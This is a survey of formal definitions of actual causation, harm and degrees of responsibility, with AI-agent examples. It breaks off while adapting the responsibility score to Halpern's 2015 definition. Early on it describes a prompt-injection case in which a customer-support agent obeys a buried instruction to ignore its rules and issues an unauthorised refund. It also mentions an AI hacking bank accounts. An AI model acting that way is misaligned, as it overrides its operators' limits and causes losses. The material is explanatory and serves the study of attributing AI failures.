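# Formal Definitions of Actual Causation, Harm and Responsibility for AI Systems

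## What is being defined: one event causing another, and causing or allowing harm

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about, as when a certain spark started a certain fire. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over what this relation is. Since 2001, computer scientists have worked on the question with them, using small models made of variables and equations, and the resulting definitions of cause have been used to define responsibility, blame and harm. AI systems are now one of the main reasons for this work, because they act on people's behalf and somebody has to establish afterwards what their actions caused.

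Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent, a language model that can look up orders and issue refunds. The agent receives a message with a buried instruction to ignore its rules and refund the order in full. It looks up the order, decides on a refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The developer has a complete record of the run and wants to know which step caused the loss. The call to the refund tool moved the money, but Shah argues that it only carried out a decision made one step earlier, so a developer who repaired the call would be fixing the wrong step. One could also trace the loss further back, to the message itself or to the people who deployed an agent that obeys such messages.

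Incidents outside the laboratory have even more contributors. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes many interconnected human habits, system failures and instances of poor oversight, among which a court must identify the contributions of particular people or companies. They call this problem cause selection, and it arises before any question of proof.

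People usually settle such matters by judgment, but a machine that has to act on the answer needs something more explicit. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give the example of a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead of it on a highway. The driver, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take over, and the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. Had it continued, both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries. Bob replies that if the car had warned him, he would have swerved around the obstacle. Whether the car harmed Bob depends on which alternative is used for comparison, and the car's software must include some choice of alternative before the emergency arises.

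Autonomous systems need a formal definition of harm because an optimising system pursues whatever objective its designers write down. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) points out that the usual objectives, such as survival time or financial cost, depend only on which outcome occurs, whereas people also care why it occurred. Designers who want a system to take account of why an outcome occurred have to express that in a form a program can compute. Beckers and colleagues gave a weaker reason, which is that autonomous systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to guide them. That was a fair description of a driving program in 2022, but it fits today's language models less well, since they can discuss harm fluently in ordinary words.

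### Particular events and general laws

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. It can be true even though many smokers never get the disease, and it does not show whether thirty years of smoking caused one man's cancer last year. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a similar contrast to distinguish type causality, which scientists mostly look for, from actual causality, which matters in court. The same distinction applies to AI. An agent that obeys buried instructions in a third of its safety tests provides evidence for a general claim about its behavior. Those tests do not show whether a buried instruction caused a particular refund, because the agent might have refunded that order anyway.

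According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, philosophers who analysed causes through counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if things had been different) worked only on claims about particular events from the 1970s until the early 2000s. They mostly left general claims to theories of probability. Models with structural equations now dominate the discussion of both. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), every existing framework defines general causation precisely, but no universal definition of actual causation has been found, and some philosophers now argue for having several.

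### A model of a forest fire

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. In one of Halpern's examples, an arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. The variable *L* is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, and *MD* (match dropped) and *FF* (forest fire) work in the same way. These three variables are endogenous, meaning that the model's equations determine them. An exogenous variable *U* covers whatever the model leaves unexplained, such as the arsonist's motives and the weather. *U* is a pair of numbers (*i*, *j*), and the first two equations are *MD* = *i* and *L* = *j*.

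The equation for *FF* depends on what the fire needs to start. In Halpern's conjunctive scenario, it needs both the match and the lightning, so *FF* = min(*L*, *MD*), which is 1 only when both are 1. In his disjunctive scenario, either is enough, so *FF* = max(*L*, *MD*).

A context is a choice of values for the exogenous variables. Here it is (1, 1), meaning that the arsonist drops the match and the lightning strikes. Solving the equations in order, from earlier variables to later ones, gives exactly one solution for each context, because no variable influences itself, directly or through other variables. Each equation runs in one direction, so lightning helps determine whether there is a fire, but putting out the fire does not undo the lightning.

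An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. To find what would have happened without the match, one replaces *MD* = *i* with *MD* = 0, keeps the context at (1, 1) and solves the equations again. In the new solution, the lightning still strikes.

| Intervention | Fire, if both are needed | Fire, if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
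| Set *MD* to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set *L* to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standard notation for the second entry in the last column is (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*MD* ← 0] *FF* = 1. This means that in model *M* and context *u*, there is still a fire if an intervention sets *MD* to 0.

These equations are claims about the world and can be false. According to McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, most philosophers who use such models read an equation as a set of counterfactuals. On that reading, *FF* = max(*L*, *MD*) means that either event alone would have burned the forest, and that if neither had happened, there would have been no fire. Others take the equations to describe a more basic relation of causal influence. On either view, if the model is wrong, a verdict about causes based on it may be wrong too.

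Even holding the context fixed takes care with a real AI agent. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object that researchers often define the cause of an agent's failure through an intervention but then identify it by reading the transcript, which cannot separate a cause from something that only accompanied the failure. They want researchers to carry out the intervention by restoring the agent to a point in the middle of its task, changing one thing in the history it sees, and letting it continue.

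Their own test shows how restoring a saved state can go wrong. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restarted from identical copies, with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restarted runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the program's position in its stream of random numbers, so the experimenters had unintentionally changed what structural models call the context. Once they saved that position too, every difference disappeared. The final results of the runs had matched even before this fix, so checking only those results would have missed the fault.

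### The but-for test and the two rock-throwers

Under the oldest test, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In a structural causal model, *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if *X* = *x* and φ both actually hold, and setting *X* to some other value *x′* makes φ false. Carro and Lagnado note that legal liability generally requires at least but-for causation.

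If the fire needs both the match and the lightning, each is a but-for cause, so the but-for test does not single out either as *the* cause. People who do single one out seem to rely on something else. In one of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, which it did. Their estimates of how likely the loss would have been without the user and without the AI did not differ significantly, yet they rated the user's causal role at 82 out of 100 and the AI's at 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack the accounts, the ratings were 51 for the user and 80 for the AI.

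Engineers use something close to the but-for test. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied teams of language-model agents that take turns at a task. They defined a decisive error as a mistaken step whose correction turns the failed run into a success, and if a run has several, they blame the earliest. After correcting the step, they also correct the later steps, whereas a clean intervention would leave the other agents to act as they would have done. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total applying the definition to 184 failures, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. Shah keeps closer to the model by drawing the step again from the same agent and running it forward many times to measure the change in the probability of the bad outcome.

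Halpern illustrates a well-known flaw in the but-for test with a story from the philosophical literature. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not.

The variables *ST* and *BT* represent Suzy's and Billy's throws, and *BS* represents the bottle shattering, with *BS* = max(*ST*, *BT*). If *ST* is set to 0, *BS* is still 1, because Billy's rock arrives a moment later. Suzy's throw is therefore not a but-for cause of the shattering, although anyone watching would say she broke the bottle. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have brought about.

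Imagining that Billy never threw makes the bottle's breaking depend on Suzy's throw, but this does not repair the test. Imagining that Suzy never threw makes it depend on Billy's throw in the same way, and he did not break the bottle. The equation does not distinguish the two throws, because it has the same form as the equation for the disjunctive forest fire, in which the match and the lightning play the same role. That fire is a case of overdetermination, where each event suffices and both operate, so neither passes the test. Halpern and Judea Pearl's solution, which they and then Halpern alone revised until 2015, begins by adding variables for whose rock hits.

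Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone in the same position. It bombs what turns out to be a refugee camp, just as a rebel group was about to massacre the refugees there. The refugees would have died anyway, so the bombing fails the but-for test, and a system that relied on the test would find that the drone did not cause their deaths.

### Doing harm and allowing it

A man holds a swimmer's head under water until she drowns. Another man stands on a jetty with a life ring at his feet, sees another swimmer in trouble, and does not throw it; she drowns too. Philosophers describe the first man as doing harm and the second as merely allowing it. Each man could have prevented a death, but most people think the first would need a much stronger justification.

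The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that people can cause harm unintentionally or allow it intentionally. A driver can kill by accident, and someone can deliberately let a child drown in order to inherit. The distinction between causing and allowing harm also doesn't clearly match the one between moving and keeping still. An actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up, and a donor who telephones a lawyer to cancel a payment may only be allowing a child to starve, though philosophers dispute both examples. Colombo's *The Doing/Allowing Distinction* (2018) treats where the line falls and whether it matters morally as separate questions. It concludes that the line does matter morally, but that some cases do not definitely fall on either side.

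Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the agent's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. An agent who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped, does the harm. An agent who removes an obstacle to the sequence, or fails to stop it, allows the harm.

Warren Quinn asked whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or an inaction. He made an exception for a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone but lets it run on to reach a destination, and counted this inaction as killing.

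Jonathan Bennett distinguished doing harm from allowing it by counting the ways the agent could have behaved. If most of them would have avoided the harm, the agent does harm, as when someone pours salt on a slug. If most would have led to the harm anyway, the agent allows it, as when someone leaves a slug in the path of a car. Quinn objected with a case in which a bomb will explode unless a man moves, because dust will otherwise settle and close the circuit that detonates it. Almost any movement would prevent the explosion, so Bennett's test classifies keeping still as doing harm.

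Fiona Woollard used Foot's idea of sequences and asked whether the agent's conduct is part of the sequence or only a condition for it. The absence of a barrier to harm is normally only a condition, so someone who removes a barrier normally allows the harm. The absence is part of the sequence in special circumstances, such as when the barrier belonged to the victim.

These accounts agree about the two drownings but disagree about removing a barrier to harm. Suppose a firefighter has put a net under a burning building, and an enemy of the person falling removes it. Quinn and Bennett treat every such removal as doing harm. On the usual reading of Foot, every such removal is allowing harm. That is hard to accept here, though it seems right for a doctor who takes one patient off a respirator to save five others. Woollard's account can separate the two cases, but only by using facts about what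 belongs to whom.

### Causing harm without doing it

Many philosophers reject the idea that doing harm is simply causing it and allowing harm is not causing it, and the drownings show why. In the first, let *H* be 1 if the man holds the swimmer under and *D* be 1 if she drowns, so that *D* = *H*. In the second, let *T* be 1 if the swimmer is in trouble and *R* be 1 if the man throws the ring, so that *D* = min(*T*, 1 − *R*), with *T* = 1 and *R* = 0 in the actual context. The swimmer lives if *H* is set to 0 in the first model or if *R* is set to 1 in the second, so both men's conduct passes the but-for test.

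Other tests give the same result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most widely accepted theories of causation count a failure to water houseplants as a cause of their death. Beckers and colleagues note that the standard definition for structural models also allows the lack of an action to be a cause. Some philosophers reply that there is also a narrower sense of "cause" that covers only doing, but it remains unclear how to define it. So showing that a system caused a harm may not settle whether the system did the harm.

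One of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm through inaction, and Richens and colleagues ask whether such inaction causes harm or only fails to give a benefit. In the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the absolute prohibitions restrict only what Claude itself does. For example, Claude must never assist an attack with biological weapons, but the prohibition does not require it always to act to prevent one. Anthropic accepts that this has unattractive results in some cases for the sake of predictability. Claude can always comply with every prohibition at once by refusing to act. A rule against *causing* such attacks, in the wide sense that includes omissions, would not guarantee this, because Claude would sometimes break it by doing nothing.

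## 2001–2015: The Halpern–Pearl definitions of an actual cause

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for a chain of events from cause to outcome, in which each event depends on the one before it. Suzy's throw fails this test too, because the last event in the chain, the bottle shattering, does not depend on the one before it. The bottle would still have shattered if her rock had missed.

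In 2001, Halpern and Pearl proposed a weaker requirement in *Causes and Explanations*. The outcome must depend on its cause under some contingency, meaning some change to the rest of the situation, but need not depend on it as things actually stood. The 2005 version of the paper illustrates this with two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down just before fire B would have arrived. Suppose firefighters had reached the house after fire A but before fire B. Without fire A, the house would then have survived, so the damage depends on fire A under that contingency.

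But as with Billy's throw, if we suppose that fire A never started, the damage depends on fire B, even though fire B never reached the house. Most of the detail in the definitions is there to exclude contingencies like this one.

### Adding the hits to the model

Since *BS* = max(*ST*, *BT*) treats the two throws alike, Halpern and Pearl added a variable *SH*, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and a variable *BH*, which is 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact. The equations become:

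- *SH* = *ST*
- *BH* = min(*BT*, 1 − *SH*)
- *BS* = max(*SH*, *BH*)

Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. This condition builds Suzy's head start into the model, although Halpern notes that the context could instead determine whose rock arrives first. Solving the equations in order gives the following values.

| Situation | *ST* | *BT* | *SH* | *BH* | *BS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
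| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Suzy throws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Billy throws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Billy throws, with *BH* held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, an intervention replaces the equation for *BH*, so Billy's rock fails to hit even though nothing is in its way.

### The three conditions

All the Halpern–Pearl definitions have the same form. In a model *M* and context *u*, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold. Here *X* may be one variable or several taken together.

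- AC1: *X* = *x* and φ both actually hold.
- AC2: φ depends on *X* = *x* under an admissible contingency.
- AC3: *X* is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 excludes events that never happened. AC3 requires that a cause have no unnecessary parts. Without AC3, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause. The 2001, 2005 and 2015 versions differ only in AC2.

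### The versions of 2001 and 2005

For the 2001 version of AC2, one divides the endogenous variables into two groups, *Z* and *W*. *Z* includes *X* and the variables that carry its influence to the outcome, which Halpern and Pearl call the active causal process. *W* contains all the others. AC2 holds if there is a division of this kind, another value *x′* for *X*, and some values *w* for *W*, such that:

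- AC2(a): (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ. If one changes *X* and sets *W* to *w*, the outcome does not occur.
- AC2(b): (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W* ← *w*, *Z′* ← *z*] φ for every subset *Z′* of *Z*, where *z* stands for the actual values. If one leaves *X* alone and sets *W* to *w*, the outcome still occurs, even after restoring any of the variables in *Z* to their actual values.

AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency. AC2(b) checks that the contingency has not interfered with the process that actually produced the outcome.

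We test Suzy's throw by putting *BT* in *W* and setting it to 0. If Suzy does not throw either, the bottle survives, so AC2(a) holds. If she throws, the bottle shatters. The variables in *Z* then already have their actual values, as the first two rows of the table show, so restoring them changes nothing. AC2(b) therefore holds too, and Suzy's throw is a cause.

For Billy's throw, the matching choice is to put *ST* in *W* and set it to 0. If neither child throws, the bottle survives, so AC2(a) holds again. If only Billy throws, the bottle shatters. But AC2(b) must also hold when *BH* is restored to its actual value of 0 (Billy's rock did not hit the bottle). The bottle then survives, as in the last row, so Billy's throw fails AC2(b).

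No other contingency makes Billy's throw a cause, because his throw can affect the bottle only through *BH*. If *BH* is in *W*, its value is fixed and his throw makes no difference. If *BH* is in *Z*, AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter even with *BH* at 0, which happens only if Suzy hits it. The bottle would then also shatter without Billy's throw, so AC2(a) fails.

Hopkins and Pearl showed in 2003 that, under this definition, loading a gun that nobody fired could be a cause of a death from another gun. The 2005 version therefore strengthens AC2(b):

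- AC2(b), 2005: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*, *W′* ← *w*, *Z′* ← *z*] φ for every subset *W′* of *W* and every subset *Z′* of *Z*.

The outcome must now still occur when one makes only some of the contingency's changes to *W*, whichever ones they are. The verdicts on Suzy and Billy stay the same.

### Halpern's change in 2015

The 2005 version still allowed contingencies unrelated to what happened. Brad Weslake described a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches match. Switch *A* is at 1, and *B* and *C* are both at −1, so the lamp is on. Intuitively, *A* contributed nothing. But if someone had moved *B* to 1, the lamp would have been on with *A* at 1 and off with *A* at 0. Under both the 2001 and the 2005 versions, that dependence is enough to make *A*'s position a cause of the lamp being on.

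Jonathan Livengood found a similar problem with elections. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the 17 votes for A are causes of A's victory and the 2 votes for B are not. If there is also a third candidate, C, who receives no votes, the votes for B become causes too. This is because if eight of A's supporters had voted for C, A would still have won, by 9 votes to 8, but if one of B's supporters had also switched to C, A and C would have tied.

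Halpern removed these contingencies by requiring every variable in *W* to keep its actual value. The whole of AC2 becomes:

- AC2, 2015: there is a set *W* of other variables, with actual values *w*, and another value *x′* for *X*, such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.

AC2(b) is no longer necessary, because leaving *X* unchanged and holding other variables at their actual values reproduces what happened, and AC1 already requires that the outcome occurred.

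Suzy's throw is a cause because, if *ST* is set to 0 while *BH* is held at its actual value of 0, *SH* is also 0 and the bottle survives. This is the last row of the table, which previously ruled out Billy's throw. Ruling out Billy's throw now takes only one step. If *BT* is set to 0, Suzy still throws, her rock hits and the bottle shatters, whichever other variables are held at their actual values. Billy's throw is not part of a larger cause either. Changing both throws would save the bottle, but AC3 excludes the pair because Suzy's throw is a cause by itself.

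The situation in the last row is odd because an accurate throw at an intact bottle fails to hit. Halpern justifies it by arguing that people who blame Suzy point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit and Billy's did not.

The lamp and election examples also give the intended results. In the lamp example, *B* has to stay at −1, so moving *A* does nothing. In the election, any eight of the votes for A together form a cause, because A would have lost if those eight people had voted for B. The votes for B are not part of any cause, whether or not C is a candidate.

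### The forest fire, when either source is enough

The 2015 change has a drawback, which appears in the forest fire example with *FF* = max(*L*, *MD*). Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the lightning is a cause, because when *MD* is put in *W* and set to 0, the forest burns if and only if lightning strikes. The match is also a cause, by the same argument with *L* and *MD* swapped.

Under the 2015 version, *MD* has to stay at 1. The forest then still burns when *L* is set to 0, so the lightning is not a cause by itself, and neither is the match, for the same reason. Setting both variables to 0 prevents the fire, and no smaller change does. The cause is therefore the pair *L* = 1 and *MD* = 1, and the match is only part of it.

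If the fire needs both sources, so that *FF* = min(*L*, *MD*), the lightning and the match are instead each a cause, and AC3 excludes the pair. Halpern considers this an advantage because the 2015 version distinguishes two situations that the earlier versions treat alike. However, when either source would be enough, it sounds strange to deny that the arsonist's match caused the fire. Halpern replies that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in the 2015 sense.

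Halpern and Pearl had considered the same restriction in 2005. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock was already using it, and they knew that it made AC2(b) redundant. They rejected it because they thought some real causes can be identified only by changing other variables. Their example was a forest fire with two arsonists, where either one's match would have been enough. In 2015 Halpern accepted a weaker verdict on that case in order to get better verdicts on others.

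The verdict also depends on how much detail the model includes. Halpern adds variables for how the fire started: *A* for lightning alone, *B* for the match alone and *C* for both together, with *FF* = max(*A*, *B*, *C*). If *B* is held at its actual value of 0 and *L* is set to 0, then *A* and *C* are also 0 and there is no fire, so the lightning is a full cause. By the same reasoning, with *A* held at 0, the match is a full cause. With only *B* added and *FF* = max(*L*, *B*), the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one.

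Halpern defends these changes of verdict by arguing that someone who includes a variable for how the fire started presumably cares how it started. Halpern and Pearl also thought that disputes about causes should become disputes about which model is better, as they often do in court. This is reasonable if people can agree on a model for independent reasons, but less so if a party to the dispute can choose the variables. The arsonist's lawyer, for example, would prefer the model that contains only *B*.

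### How the versions are related

Halpern proved that all three versions count a single event as a cause if it passes the but-for test. For such an event, *W* can be left empty. AC2(a) is then the but-for test itself, and AC2(b) holds because restoring variables to their actual values only reproduces what happened. The versions can therefore differ on a single event only if it fails the but-for test.

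Halpern also proved that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier versions. In the forest fire example, the 2015 cause is the pair *L* = 1 and *MD* = 1. To show that *L* = 1 is a cause in the earlier sense, the proof moves *MD* into the contingency and sets it to 0. Setting *L* to 0 as well prevents the fire, which satisfies AC2(a). AC2(b) requires that the fire still occur when *L* stays at 1. If it did not, changing *MD* alone would have prevented the fire, so the match would have been a cause by itself and the pair would not have been minimal. The same reasoning about minimality covers the other cases that AC2(b) requires.

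The converse is false, as Weslake's lamp shows. Beckers (2021) adds in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* that every part of a cause under the 2005 version is a cause under the 2001 version. So if parts count as causes, each revision removed some causes and added none.

### How hard it is to decide

Even with a complete and correct model, finding out whether one event caused another can take a very long time. The 2015 version of the definition requires finding a set of variables to hold fixed. In a model with 30 variables, a single candidate cause leaves 29 others, each of which can be held fixed or not. That gives 2²⁹ possible sets, or about 537 million, and each additional variable doubles the number.

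Checking a proposed answer is much easier. Given the set *W* and the new value *x′*, one only has to solve the equations once and see whether the outcome still occurs. Problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly belong to the class NP. Halpern showed that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, although many cases are easy.

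When the candidate cause consists of several events, one must also show that no smaller part of it would qualify, which a single example cannot establish. Because the general problem requires both finding an example for the whole candidate and ruling out any for its smaller parts, it is complete for a somewhat harder class, called *D*₁ᴾ.

The earlier versions are harder still, because even checking a proposed contingency is slow. AC2(b) must hold for every subset of *Z*, and in the 2005 version for every subset of *W* as well, so the number of checks can double with each added variable. Deciding causation is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ under the 2001 version, one level above NP in the standard ranking of difficulty, and for the class *D*₂ᴾ under the 2005 version.

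### The dispute over the right definition

Researchers developed this series of definitions by finding a case where the current definition gave a counterintuitive answer, changing the definition to fix it, and then finding another such case. Beckers argues that this method cannot produce agreement, because there are too many cases and people's intuitions about them differ.

Beckers starts instead from an idea that Pearl had endorsed in 2000 and then left undeveloped, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome (the NESS test). This requires a definition of "sufficient". Some events are directly sufficient for an outcome if fixing them produces it whatever values the other variables take. They are strongly sufficient if a series of directly sufficient steps leads from them to the outcome. *X* = *x* is then a cause of *Y* = *y* if both events happened,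 *X* is minimal, and there is a set *W* of other variables such that:

- *X* = *x*, together with the actual values of *W*, is strongly sufficient for *Y* = *y* through some set of variables *N*;
- for some other value *x′*, *X* = *x′* together with the same values of *W* is not strongly sufficient for *Y* = *y* through *N* or any part of it.

Suzy's throw guarantees her hit, and her hit guarantees that the bottle shatters, whatever Billy does. Billy's throw does not guarantee a hit, so only Suzy's throw is a cause.

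This was one of twelve definitions that Beckers built by combining six meanings of "sufficient" with two of "necessary". Another of the twelve is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version, and none is equivalent to the 2001 or 2005 version. This supports the 2015 version without relying on intuitions about particular examples. Beckers still prefers the definition with strong sufficiency, partly because of a case from Rosenberg and Glymour.

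In Rosenberg and Glymour's case, a gang leader orders an obedient gang to join in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one shot would have been enough to kill. Let *D* be 1 if the leader acts, *X* be 1 if a follower shoots, and *Y* be 1 if the victim dies, with *X* = *D* and *Y* = max(*X*, *D*). If the leader had not acted, nobody would have shot, so the leader's act is a but-for cause. The follower's shot makes no difference while *D* stays at 1. It is not part of a larger cause either, because *D* = 1 is a cause by itself. Under the 2015 version, only the leader caused the death, a verdict they call morally intolerable. Under Beckers's definition, the follower's shot is also a cause, because it guarantees the death whatever the leader does.

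An example about a vote on a ranch supports Beckers less than it first appears to. Five people vote 0 or 1. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first disagrees with them, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. In the example, the first two vote 1 and the others vote 0, so the result is 1. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes caused this result. Under the 2015 version, only the first vote is a cause by itself, but the second is part of a cause together with any one of the three votes for 0, because changing both votes would change the result to 0.

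Halpern adds variables that record which rule decided the result, and this makes the first two votes causes. Beckers reports that the sufficiency definition selects exactly those two votes as causes without the extra variables. But as Beckers states it, the definition also makes the third person's vote of 0 a cause, because the first person's 1 and the last three people's 0s guarantee the result however the second person votes, and would not if the third person had voted 1.

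Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and thinks one can show at most that it is useful. Some philosophers go further and argue that there is no single relation to define. Halpern's pollution example makes that view plausible. In it, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 50, each company is a cause under the earlier versions and part of a cause under the 2015 version. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the 2015 version. Under the earlier versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100.

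Halpern notes that the law would typically want to call B a contributing cause, and he doubts that this should depend on what A could have dumped. The 2015 definition suits someone who wants to know which company could have saved the fish by holding back, but not a court that wants to identify everyone who contributed.

### Computing causes in 2026

Researchers who write programs to find causes have mostly not waited for this dispute to end. Two methods published in 2026 use Halpern's 2015 version, partly because it takes less computation. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) wanted a program that finds every cause of an outcome, since scores for responsibility and harm may require the full list. Earlier programs found one smallest cause or could not guarantee finding them all.

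Their program works backwards from the outcome that did not happen. For the bottle to survive, *SH* and *BH* must both be 0, so the program lists every combination of values for which this is true. It then goes through sets of variables that could influence the bottle and, for each set, searches the list for a combination that fits the actual context and the actual values of the variables held fixed. In the rock-throwing model, the program finds two causes, Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit, both by holding *BH* at 0. Woydt and colleagues proved that the method finds every actual cause and nothing else.

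They tested it on 390 randomly generated models with 3 to 15 two-valued variables, and it finished on all of them. With 16 variables, it ran out of memory on a machine with 32 gigabytes. Each new variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so doubling the memory would allow only about one more variable.

None of those models was a trained system. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) looks for the causes of a neural network's predictions. It uses a causal model for the facts that the network receives as inputs, and treats the trained network as one more equation that turns those facts into a score.

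In their example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more means high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. If the expenses had been low, the score would have been 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Changing the cashflow alone does not make the applicant low risk, because in this context the equations then turn unsecured exposure on. But if one holds unsecured exposure at its actual value, just as one holds Billy's miss fixed, the score falls below 0.5, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

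The example also shows how much the answer depends on the equations. Strobel and colleagues say that negative cashflow tends to produce unsecured exposure, but in this context an unexplained background factor reverses the relation, so that *removing* the negative cashflow produces the exposure. Anyone who doubts that equation has reason to doubt the second cause.

For each candidate cause, every other variable can either follow its equation or stay at its actual value. Their program tests many combinations of these choices at once by leaving many of the choices open and calculating the lowest and highest scores that could result. If both scores mean high risk, it discards the whole group of combinations. If both mean low risk, it has found a cause. Otherwise it splits the group in two by settling one more choice, and repeats the calculation for each smaller group.

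With a limit of 180 seconds, the program found every minimal cause in all test models with up to 28 variables. Each variable can be a candidate cause, held fixed or neither, which gives about 23 trillion combinations for 28 variables. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all timed out at 34. Trying every combination stopped working beyond 20 variables. Running times changed little between networks with 96 and 8,160 hidden units. About 69% of the completed runs found more than one minimal cause, so a program that reported only one would often have left out others.

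Strobel and colleagues also trained a network to select which households in the main US food-assistance program to check for incorrect benefits. They based the causal model on the program's federal regulations. Finding all the causes for a selected household took a median of 4.6 seconds. When they ignored the relations between the inputs, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were false according to the causal model. Even 23 causes is a long list for a household that wants to know why the network selected it.

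Users of both programs have to supply the causal model themselves, and Strobel and colleagues' program accepts only two-valued variables. To find the cause of the refund in Shah's customer-support example with either program, someone would first have to describe what the agent read, decided and did in at most a few dozen variables, with an equation for each.

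## From 2004: Degrees of responsibility and blame

The definitions of actual causation do not rank the causes they identify, so a household with a long list of causes for its selection cannot tell which mattered most.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) illustrates the problem with an election between Mr. B and Mr. G. If Mr. B wins 6–5, any one of his six voters could have made him lose by voting the other way, but if he wins 11–0, no single voter could have. Under the but-for test, the first victory has six causes and the second has none, while under the 2001 definition every vote for Mr. B is a cause in both elections. Neither result fits the ordinary view that a voter in the 11–0 election had some responsibility for the outcome, but less than one of Mr. B's voters in the 6–5 election.

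### The formula

A vote in the 11–0 election counts as a cause under the 2001 definition because the result would depend on it if enough other people had voted differently. Chockler and Halpern measure how far away that contingency is by counting the changes needed to reach it. The degree of responsibility of *X* = *x* for an outcome φ is:

- 0, if *X* = *x* is not a cause of φ;
- 1/(*k* + 1), if it is, where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values to reach a contingency that satisfies AC2.

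In the 6–5 election, nobody else has to switch for a winning vote to be decisive, so *k* is 0 and each winning voter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people have to switch, making the count 6–5, before a given voter's vote is decisive, so *k* is 5 and the degree is 1/6. Anyone who voted for the loser has degree 0.

| Result | *k* | Degree of each winning voter | Total for all winning voters |
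|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 | 2.00 |

As the last column shows, six people can each have degree 1 for the same victory, so these scores are not shares of a fixed total. Halpern notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the scores lie between 0 and 1 but do not behave like probabilities.

Only changes add to *k*, so holding a variable at its actual value does not increase it. Suzy's throw therefore has degree 1, because the shattering depends on it once *BH* is held at 0. Chockler and Halpern concede that this contingency may be unreasonable, since it requires Billy's accurate throw to miss. If one excludes it, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw only if Billy does not throw, which is one change, so Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. Billy's degree is 0 in both cases.

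### The calculation under the 2015 definition

Halpern's 2015 definition does not allow other variables to change, so *k* would have no changes to count. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) adapts the score to this definition. The degree of responsibility is 1/*m*, where *m* is the smallest possible value of the number of events in the joint cause plus the number of variables held fixed.

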